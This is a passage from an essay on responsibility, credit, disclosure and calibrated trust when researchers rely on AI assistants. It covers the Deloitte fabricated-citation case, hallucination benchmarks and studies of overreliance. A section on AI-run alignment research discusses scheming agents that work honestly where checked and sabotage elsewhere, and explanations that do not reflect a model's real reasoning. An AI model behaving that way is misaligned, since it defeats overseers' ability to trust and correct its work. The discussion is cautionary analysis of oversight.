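Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. Whether a consequence counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe it. We can always foresee that the assistant might get something wrong, but nobody could have foreseen the exact fault in the archive search. If the broad description is enough, there is never a gap, but then the driver seems no more responsible than someone whose doctor had declared them safe to drive after ten years without a seizure. It seems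 better to ask whether the risk was reasonable. The researcher who tested the assistant on fifty reports took a reasonable risk, so they did nothing wrong, but they are still responsible for taking it and should repair the damage.

Koskinen worries that nobody in science can properly take responsibility for what an opaque AI does, which resembles Matthias's worry. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity. Peters is partly right, since the head of a laboratory can't directly observe a colleague's thinking either and still takes responsibility for giving them the job. However, the colleague can answer for their own part of the work.

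Contrary to Matthias, Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. Those responsible for a mistaken paper could include the researcher, the developer, the employer who bought the assistant and perhaps the journal. The practical danger is that each waits for another to act. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that debates about AI have focused on who is liable for an action and, to some extent, on who must justify it, but that responsibility also includes a duty of care for a task. A developer with such a duty would have to tell users about the fault in the archive search as soon as it learned of it, whether or not anyone was to blame.

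### Less credit, the same blame

So far, using AI has made little difference to what a researcher must answer for, but it makes more difference to credit. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, point out that people can deserve blame for a bad outcome merely by being careless, but to deserve credit for a good one they have to put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. A student who hands in an essay from ChatGPT has done none of these, so they deserve little credit if it is good. If it contains a damaging falsehood, they still deserve blame for not checking.

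In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether the public agrees. They surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore in 2023. Each participant read about a character called Robin who produced a blog post, skimmed it and put it online. Robin either wrote the post without AI, used a standard language model or used a model trained further on Robin's past writing. The post then did a lot of good or a lot of harm, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

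Robin received about 19 fewer points of credit in the United Kingdom, 25 fewer in the United States and 12 fewer in China when using the standard model than when writing by hand. A programming error invalidated this comparison in Singapore. Blame stayed about the same in the United States and China, but in the United Kingdom it rose by 11 points with the standard model and 13 with the personalised one.

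Robin got roughly as much credit with the personalised model as with no AI. Participants may have felt that Robin had already done the work by writing the posts the model was trained on. This makes some sense for style, but it would be a poor reason to credit a researcher with a finding, because a model trained on someone's old papers may match their style and still produce a conclusion they have never considered.

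#### The achievement gap

If AI does more of the work that used to earn credit, some good results may be nobody's achievement. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, call these cases achievement gaps and argue that they threaten meaningful work because achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who include both of them, expect that many people will supervise models that produce what skilled workers once produced and got credit for. Version 4 of the four-day week study would be an example if its conclusion turned out to be true and useful to employers, because the researcher had only glanced at the abstract and would have little to be proud of.

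In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) objects that the thesis is ambiguous. Its weak version holds only that automation may cause achievement gaps. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that people will achieve less overall. A researcher who no longer spends six months screening papers could use the time to run a trial of their own, though that depends partly on their employer, who might prefer that they do more reviews.

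#### Whether the asymmetry is unfair

It can be fair for users to lose credit for successes and keep the blame for failures, because the credit and the blame are for different things. The researcher in version 3 loses credit for weighing the trials because they did not weigh them, but they told readers that the conclusion was true, so they keep the blame for a careless mistake.

Other jobs that involve vouching for someone else's work are similar. An engineer who passes a bridge as safe gets no credit for its design but faces serious blame if it collapses because of a crack that any competent inspector would have seen, and few people think this is unfair.

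However, inspectors can earn a reputation for inspecting well. If researchers can be blamed for vouching carelessly, then one who vouches carefully and catches the assistant's mistakes deserves some credit. The experiment did not measure how much credit people would give, because Robin never did more than skim the post.

The asymmetry does become unfair when someone has to vouch for work they have no real chance to check. Suppose a firm expects an analyst to use AI to produce ten reports a week, each of which used to take a month, and then disciplines the analyst for a false reference. The analyst may deserve some blame for signing. But the managers are responsible too, by Lauwaert and Oimann's reasoning, because they chose the pace and could foresee the result.

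### Fabricated references in a government report

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The following month Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, found errors in it and alerted the media, as Fortune (2025) reported.

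The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, later released its correspondence under freedom of information law. On 22 August a journalist told the department that the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them on five pages, and it also cited a real article under a false title. Five days later the journalist asked about a court case. According to a second set of the department's documents, Deloitte had quoted two sentences from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order. The order contained neither the sentences nor those paragraphs, and the report had misspelled the judge's name.

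Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte for a full check of the references and a "personal assurance" that the final report would be correct. On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw wrote back on 8 September that nobody had told her department. Her department had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code, and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked the firm to correct what it had told Finance and to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

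Deloitte repaid the money, about 22% of the contract. Its Chief Risk Officer directed a review of the documents, and the government published a corrected version in October. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported a similar problem in a Deloitte report for a Canadian government.

Responsibility was easy to assign here. Anyone who searched a library catalogue could have discovered that Crawford's books did not exist, and by 2025 it was well known that language models invent references. So this was ordinary carelessness, with no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Deloitte answered to the client that had paid for the report, and nobody in the released letters asks an AI company for anything. The department could have noticed the problem three days before delivery, when its staff sent Deloitte a list of broken links in the footnotes, but they treated these as formatting problems.

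The case also shows that a task described as "formatting" can involve more than format. Formatting a citation is a standard example of routine delegation, but an AI that completes a citation by supplying a source has helped decide what the report presents as evidence.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This may be true, because the review also relied on interviews and an analysis of the computer system. But if a finding stands unchanged after losing a source, the source was not supporting it, and the footnote misled readers. Rishniw had warned that the errors could undermine the substance of the analysis as well as its credibility. A refund and a corrected footnote compensate the client, but people on welfare, who had the most at stake in the findings, still do not know whether the errors undermined the analysis.

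The new version did mention AI. In its letter of 26 September, Deloitte said the methodology now recorded the tools the department had agreed to for the technical work. The letter did not mention adding anything about the AI that had completed the citations. By that account, the new version told readers that Deloitte had used AI for something that caused no known errors, but not that AI had probably contributed to the false references.

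### How often researchers disclose AI

Researchers also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Mirończuk describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway with 402 members of the American public. Participants thought it less morally acceptable for a scientist to delegate part of the research process to a language model than to a PhD student. They also trusted the scientist less to oversee future projects and expected the work to be less accurate. Nobody told them whether the scientist had checked the output, so they may have assumed the scientist had not. Other scientists might judge differently, particularly now that so many of them use AI themselves.

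He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI. Nearly all of these policies allowed AI use but required disclosure. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, but He and Bu estimate that about forty papers in that period showed statistical signs of AI text for every one that disclosed it. AI text increased just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

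These figures don't show that thousands of authors broke the rules. The method estimates the amount of AI text in a large group of papers, and can't distinguish a sentence AI polished from an argument it invented. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may be older than their journal's policy.

More recent counts are much higher. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of those at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie read all 152 preprints that appeared in two fields of mathematics between 14 and 18 September 2026.

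| Statement in the preprint | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

53 of the 67 papers with a statement reported using AI for the mathematics itself. De Bie thinks a third of all papers is probably an underestimate of actual use. That seems likely, although it is impossible to tell whether an author who made no statement used AI. De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement if they had none. Some of the 33 replies he had received were AI-generated.

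A high rate of disclosure may not mean much. Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained an identical statement that a model had helped with tasks such as rephrasing and grammar and that the authors took full responsibility for the content. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* calls such statements "performative disclosures", which satisfy a rule without informing anyone. Some of the 95 may describe the use of AI accurately, but a reader can't tell which.

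### What disclosure can and cannot show

Resnik and Hosseini have proposed a threshold for when authors must disclose their use of AI. As Mirończuk summarises it, disclosure should be mandatory only if the use is "intentional and substantial", meaning that the AI's output either affects the study's conclusions or directly influences its wording. Disclosure should be optional for uses such as editing, brainstorming and finding references, and unnecessary for incidental uses, such as accepting a suggested phrase.

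The threshold sensibly spares authors from reporting every spelling correction. It clearly covers version 3 of the four-day week study, since an assistant that weighs the trials affects the conclusion. Version 1 is harder to classify because finding references is on the optional list, but an assistant that fails to find the one trial in which output fell also affects the conclusion. Similarly, a Deloitte consultant who didn't know that the AI had invented a source could reasonably have classed completing citations as optional, even though the invented source made the task substantial. A safer rule would classify each task by how an AI error in it could affect the conclusion.

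In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements about AI use. He served on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, and he calls its disclosure rule too vague to be useful. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. One group of authors admitted that a model had generated their entire paper and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past the referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their model.

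Even a detailed statement of AI use may not show how the author evaluated the output. Mirończuk gives the example "I used model X to suggest citations", which leaves open whether the author read the suggested papers, rejected any of them or could say why they matter. How fully and honestly an author discloses their use of AI therefore doesn't establish whether they checked the resulting claims or have warrant for them.

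Authors could also report how they checked the AI's work. De Bie asks them to name the model, the theorem or section it worked on and what it did there. The researcher in the four-day week study could add that the assistant screened 400 papers, and that they rechecked 60 of these and found one wrongly excluded. Readers would then have some idea how many trials might be missing, and the researcher would have a claim to credit for careful work.

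Mirończuk accepts that people can also lie about checking. He thinks a better test of warrant is to question the authors, as examiners do with a thesis and referees with a paper. The SODA authors had not read the proofs, so they could have disclosed every model they used and still failed that test.

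## Calibrated trust in an AI research assistant

One group of SODA authors submitted a paper they had never read. Few researchers would do that, but most can't check all of an assistant's work and still save time. A researcher who rechecks 60 of the 400 papers the assistant screened is trusting it with the other 340. Whether that is careless depends on how often the assistant makes screening mistakes and how serious the consequences would be.

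### Trust and reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Someone may not trust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or may trust the adviser but decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the source is on a given task. If an assistant summarizes trials correctly 95 times in 100, a researcher with calibrated trust is about 95% confident in a summary they haven't checked. If the assistant is right only 70 times in 100 about which trial deserves more weight, the researcher is about 70% confident in those judgments, even if the two kinds of answer sound similar.

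The stakes also affect what the researcher should do with a summary. Being 95% confident may be enough for a remark in a seminar but not for advice to a firm with a thousand staff. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition on which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

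This is convenient for experiments, but it judges people in hindsight. Someone who reasonably accepts an answer that is 99% likely to be right will occasionally be wrong, and it would be odd to criticise them for it. It is better to reserve "overreliance" for errors a person could and should have caught.

### Why a good record may not carry over

A researcher can estimate an assistant's reliability from its record, but a short record doesn't establish much. In the archive search, the assistant found all fifty reports the researcher already knew about. An assistant that misses 3% of reports would still find all fifty more than a fifth of the time.

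Even a longer record of an AI's performance may cover the wrong task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of what models can do. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came top of this index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch also tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

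The mathematician Najib Idrissi, who uses language models heavily in his research, warns in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that a system may perform differently after an update, on another subject, or on the different problems people give it when they change how they work. For example, a researcher who finds that the assistant handles simple trials well will probably start giving it complicated ones, and its record on the simple ones will make it look more reliable than it now is. Idrissi therefore recommends that people keep auditing a system after it has earned their trust, because otherwise they would not know if it stopped deserving it.

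Some errors follow a pattern that people can learn. If the assistant tends to confuse output per hour with output per week, the researcher can trust its summaries except where a trial reports both. Schemmer and colleagues contrast these errors with random ones, which nobody can pick out. If all of an AI's errors were random, people would do best to always follow it if it performs better than they do on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. But this assumes that they have only the AI's answer and their own opinion to go on, and a researcher can usually open the original paper.

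### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *L* the loss from acting on an error, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) · *L*. The check removes a share *d* of that loss, so it is worth making when

(1 − *p*) · *L* · *d* > *c*.

Suppose that acting on a wrong summary would lead to 100 hours of rework, and that reading the original paper takes two hours and catches four errors in five. Then *L* = 100, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.8. If the summary has a 95% chance of being right (*p* = 0.95), the check saves 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 hours on average, more than the two hours it takes. If *p* = 0.98, it saves only 1.6 hours and isn't worth making. The time saved equals the time spent at *p* = 0.975.

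The answer is different at 95% than at 98%, and researchers rarely know an assistant's reliability that precisely. Even fifty correct summaries in a row would not show which figure was right. The researcher also has to use the right *p*. If a conclusion depends on twenty summaries, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, then *p* is the chance that all twenty are right, which is only about 82%.

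The loss may also fall on other people. If a firm cuts its working week because of a mistaken paper, its staff may lose far more than 100 hours. A researcher who counts only the time they would spend redoing their own work will therefore check too little. The quality of the check also matters. Asking the assistant whether it is sure takes seconds, but won't reveal a mistake that the assistant can't recognise.

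The rule leaves out some of the value of checking. Each check also improves the researcher's estimate of *p*, which is a reason to check a few outputs at random even when no single check would justify the time it takes. The rule also leaves out the researcher's need to defend the conclusion. A reader who asks for reasons won't be satisfied to hear that checking wasn't worth two hours.

### What "hallucination rates" measure

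Published test scores are a possible source for the missing value of *p*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives each model a "hallucination rate" based on a test of factual knowledge. The table shows some of its figures for autumn 2026. The November figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

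| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The 59% in the first row is not the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are false. The test behind it, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks difficult questions with short answers and tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

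The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. So it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. To find out how many of its answers are wrong, we also need its accuracy. Let *a* be the share of questions it answers correctly and *h* its hallucination rate. If we treat partly correct answers as not given, the share of its answers that are wrong is

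*h*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one answers 59% of the other 400 incorrectly and declines the rest, it gives 236 wrong answers, about 28% of all its answers. If the other model answers only 4% of those 400 incorrectly, it gives 16 wrong answers, about 2.6% of its total. The 60% accuracy is an assumption, but Artificial Analysis published the real accuracy of both Gemini models. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, which means that about 7% of Carbon's answers and about 4% of Argon's were wrong. Argon answered fewer questions correctly, but a user could put more trust in the answers it gave.

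A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*). The October update removed questions that had become too easy or were already public (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the autumn figures aren't comparable with older ones.

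None of these percentages is the *p* that the researcher needs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current test as 3,000 questions that models answer without tools, while a research assistant can look things up. Jackson and colleagues argue that what a model already knows still matters, because it has to understand a field's terms and abbreviations to search well. But summarising a trial report it has been given is a different task from recalling a fact. The rates are more useful as a sign of how a model behaves when it can't find something. If the assistant can't tell how a firm measured its output, the researcher is much better off if it says so than if it guesses.

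### Measuring whether people rely appropriately

Measuring a person's reliance on an AI also requires knowing what they would have thought without it. If a researcher and an AI assistant both exclude a trial, the researcher may have followed the assistant or may have reached the same view alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Their measure leaves out cases where the first answer already agrees with the advice.

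In the remaining cases they measure two things. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept their own answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses the same measures in an experiment, writes them as

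relative AI reliance = correct switches / (correct switches + wrong refusals to switch)

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / (correct refusals to switch + wrong switches)

with slightly different names for the terms.

Suppose the researcher decides whether to include each of 100 trials and then sees the assistant's decisions. They disagree about 30. The assistant is right about 20 of these, and the researcher switches to its answer on 16, so relative AI reliance is 16/20 = 0.8. The researcher is right about the other 10 but keeps their own answer on only 4, so relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4.

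The researcher decides 20 of the 30 disputed trials correctly, the same number they would have got right by accepting the assistant's decision every time. Their judgment improves some decisions and spoils just as many. A single accuracy score would not show this, but the two measures show that the researcher defers too easily when the assistant is wrong.

However, if nothing distinguished the assistant's 10 errors from its 20 correct decisions, always following it would have been the best policy, even though that gives a relative self-reliance of 0. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing people's results with the best result anyone could get from the information in both the person's own prediction and the AI's.

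Both approaches also require the person to form their own view before seeing the AI's. In version 3 of the four-day week study, the researcher never weighs most of the trials, so they have no views of their own on those trials to compare with the assistant's. They could test how well they rely on the assistant by weighing a few trials before looking at its answers. The experiments on overreliance suggest why the order matters.

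### When several models agree

Researchers often put the same question to a second or third model. Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.14%.

Now suppose that 8% of questions mislead all three models, perhaps because an influential review misreported a trial and all three learned from it. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall. But when all three agree, they are wrong about 8.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than one model alone.

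Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because the models' errors aren't independent. He is drawing on his experience as a mathematician and hasn't measured how strongly the errors are correlated, which probably varies a lot between subjects. But there are good reasons to expect some correlation, since companies train their models on much of the same text and for similar purposes.

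Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because if two models give opposite answers, at least one is wrong and the researcher knows what to check. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources would go wrong for different reasons. A second model that reads the same misleading review adds little, while the original trial data could expose the mistake. The several checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were stronger evidence than several chatbots would have been, because different programmers had written the checkers to apply exact rules.

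### What would make an assistant trustworthy

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask what AI systems would need to be like to deserve people's trust as sources of knowledge. The paper comes from Google DeepMind and Google Research. It concerns "epistemic AI agents", which pursue goals such as finding out the truth without sustained human input and which change what other people come to know. It sets three conditions for trusting one:

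1. The agent must have demonstrable competence in the relevant field.
2. Its claims must be falsifiable, meaning that people can examine them and show them to be wrong.
3. It must behave as an intellectually virtuous person would.

A competent agent should get facts right, but it should also be able to separate established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and to explain why experts disagree. It should keep its knowledge consistent as things change. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it should reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's positions. It should also be able to judge how far to trust other agents that give it information.

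To be falsifiable, an agent should provide a record of the evidence and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and what would overturn its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues count an agent as virtuous if it is reliably truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge, and ready to revise its beliefs, whatever is going on inside it. This definition avoids the dispute about whether an AI can really believe or assert anything, but it means we can judge an agent's virtue only by its behaviour.

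The paper adds that agents should serve people's own aims as inquirers. These aims can conflict. Someone who wants a quick answer today may also want to understand the subject next year, and an agent that always supplies the answer may help with the first aim but hinder the second. Trust also depends on the institutions and technical systems around the agent. Marchal and colleagues suggest secure credentials that identify an agent and its owner, signed records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of basic knowledge that people have vetted and protected.

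Falsifiability is the most useful of these conditions for someone who has to defend a conclusion, because they can test a record of how the assistant weighed the trials and, if it holds up, repeat it to a critic. But Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models can produce plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer, so the record may be inaccurate. A researcher can still check whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. If they do, it matters much less whether the model used them to reach it.

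This works as long as somebody can judge the reasons. Marchal and colleagues expect that if agents come to know more than people in important areas, people will no longer be able to tell whether an agent's answer is correct and will have to assess how the agent reached it, including whether its reasoning is consistent and testable.

### AI-run safety research

That may happen first in AI safety research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and some researchers hope that AI will do much of this work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models, with some human supervision, can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. Anthropic has also built agents that audit new models for signs of misalignment. If such agents one day conclude that a system far more capable than any person is safe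 to release, people may be unable to check that conclusion.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks "we have a real shot" at doing so but that there are many ways to fail. A central difficulty is evaluation, because automating the research is safe only if people can tell good work from bad. They can evaluate the output, for instance by rerunning an experiment, or the process, by studying how the AI behaves and whether its good behaviour extends to new situations.

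Carlsmith's hopeful case begins with the fact that much of alignment research is empirical, so people can assess it roughly as they assess other science. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to detect hidden aims in a model. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether the method finds it. They don't need to trust the AI that proposed the method, because they know the right answer. Methods that pass such tests could then help people supervise more conceptual research, which experiments can't test, so the range of work people can check and trust would grow gradually.

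The sceptical case is that this progression may fail unnoticed. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan to build agents that can do empirical alignment research and to confirm that the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that even agents that aren't scheming could produce a compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessment. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding what a set of experiments shows about a system that nobody has built yet. An agent can do all the experiments correctly and still get this wrong, just as the assistant in version 3 could summarise every trial correctly but weigh the trials badly.

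A reader who replied to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong adds that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while people can rely only on their own judgment, which may be faulty, to tell whether a system is aligned. People can also recover from failed attempts to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from releasing a dangerous system they believed was safe.

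Scheming would undermine the evidence on which calibrated trust depends. An AI's track record helps us predict its future performance only if it behaves the same way when the stakes are high. A scheming agent might work honestly on tasks it expects people to check, but sabotage the rest. Asking other agents to review its work would help less than it seems to, since copies of the same model may share its mistakes and its aims.

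The hopeful view is more convincing about particular methods than about the final judgment that a system is safe. Planting a hidden aim in a model tests whether a method can find the kinds of aims researchers know how to plant. Success on that test is weaker evidence that the method would find an aim that arose by itself in a more capable model, just as a record on simple trials is weak evidence about complicated ones. But the sceptics haven't shown that fuzzy tasks can't be made more precise. Research that breaks a vague judgment into parts people can test would weaken their argument, and AI could help with that research.

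The checking rule gives limited guidance here because it compares checking with not checking and leaves out the option of not acting on the conclusion. Suppose that *p* = 0.98, that the loss from a mistake is 1,000,000 and that the best available check catches only 1% of errors. The check is worth up to 200, so it may well be justified under the rule, but an expected loss of 19,800 remains afterwards. If no check could catch the error, *d* would be 0 and no check would be justified, however terrible the loss. A company that has only its AI agents' assurance that a new system is safe can still decide not to release it.

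## Overreliance and mistaking the AI's conclusion for one's own

A company that has only its AI agents' assurance that a system is safe at least knows this. People who work with an assistant every day can lose track of when they are relying only on its word. They may accept an answer they should have checked, and a month later remember having worked it out themselves.

Suppose the assistant in the four-day week study reports that the large trial should outweigh the small one. This is wrong because staff in the large trial rated their own productivity. The researcher is overrelying on the assistant if they accept its answer when a look at the trial report would have exposed the mistake. If years of accepting such answers make them worse at weighing trials unaided, they have lost a skill. If they misremember the comparison as their own work, that is source confusion. If they believe they could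 explain the weighting but couldn't do so when an examiner asked, they have an illusion of understanding.

Any of these four can occur without the others. Someone can remember exactly which conclusions came from the assistant and still overestimate how well they understand them. Someone else can understand a true conclusion perfectly but forget where it came from. Most experiments measure only one of the four, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest.

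### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning.

In their experiments, Shaw and Nave used short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each tried seven problems; 121 of them worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

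People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for people working alone), although about half of what the chatbot told them was false.

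The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were already tempting, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also count every accepted error as surrender, although some participants may have tried to check the answer and failed.

Participants had little reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time. If they had behaved the same way with a better one, access would have raised their scores as long as it was right about more than 36% of the problems. With one that was right 95% of the time, they would have scored about 69%. So following the chatbot was not foolish on average, but accepting its wrong answers was still overreliance, because anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers.

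The result about confidence is more worrying for research. People who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident, so they couldn't use their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

An assistant can also make people answer when they should not. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded people for accuracy and let them suspend judgment. The AI advice was usually wrong, but it still made them less willing to say they didn't know. The paper argues that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. That argument is weaker if they couldn't tell how unreliable it was. The effect would still matter a great deal in a review of trials, where "we can't tell yet" is often the right conclusion.

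Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about the task, while those more confident in themselves reported more. The results are self-reported, and the correlations don't show causation. The survey also didn't measure mistakes, and someone who thinks less about a task that the AI handles well may be relying on it reasonably.

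### Losing the skill

Researchers can see overreliance in the answers people accept while using an AI, but to detect a loss of skill, they have to test how people do without it.

Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

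*PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million student interactions with an adaptive tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that an AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that surrender explains a pattern like this better than offloading. Calculators and spreadsheets also saved students a lot of work, but they left the reasoning to the student and didn't produce the same decline.

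These students never built the skill, while the doctors seem to have lost one they had. The difference matters for authorship because an experienced researcher who delegates the weighing of trials can still do it unaided for a while, and a doctoral student may not be able to. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students in science and engineering, suggests that students who delegate may become less able to do the work, which gives them more reason to delegate. This cycle is a hypothesis, and showing that it happens would require following the same students for years. The study also found that neither seniority nor experience with AI automatically made students more responsible users.

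Losing skill also makes checking less useful, because someone who no longer weighs trials well will catch fewer errors. They may then rationally decide to check less.

### Whose essay and whose idea

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays while wearing a headset that recorded their brains' electrical activity. Of the three groups of 18, one could use only ChatGPT, another could use websites but no language models, and the third had no help. Participants had 20 minutes for each essay and chose from questions such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support.

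After the first session, Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of the 18 couldn't do so correctly, compared with 2 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also reported the lowest sense of ownership and the unaided group the highest, though half of the ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of their essays. Brain recordings showed the weakest connectivity between regions in the ChatGPT group. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

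*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) objects that the study's sample was far too small for the number of comparisons, and calculates that this design would need about 159 participants. It also points out that the group with fewer "significant connections" wasn't necessarily thinking less. People who used websites quoted their own essays just as well as people who had no help, which counts against the idea that more outside help always means more cognitive debt.

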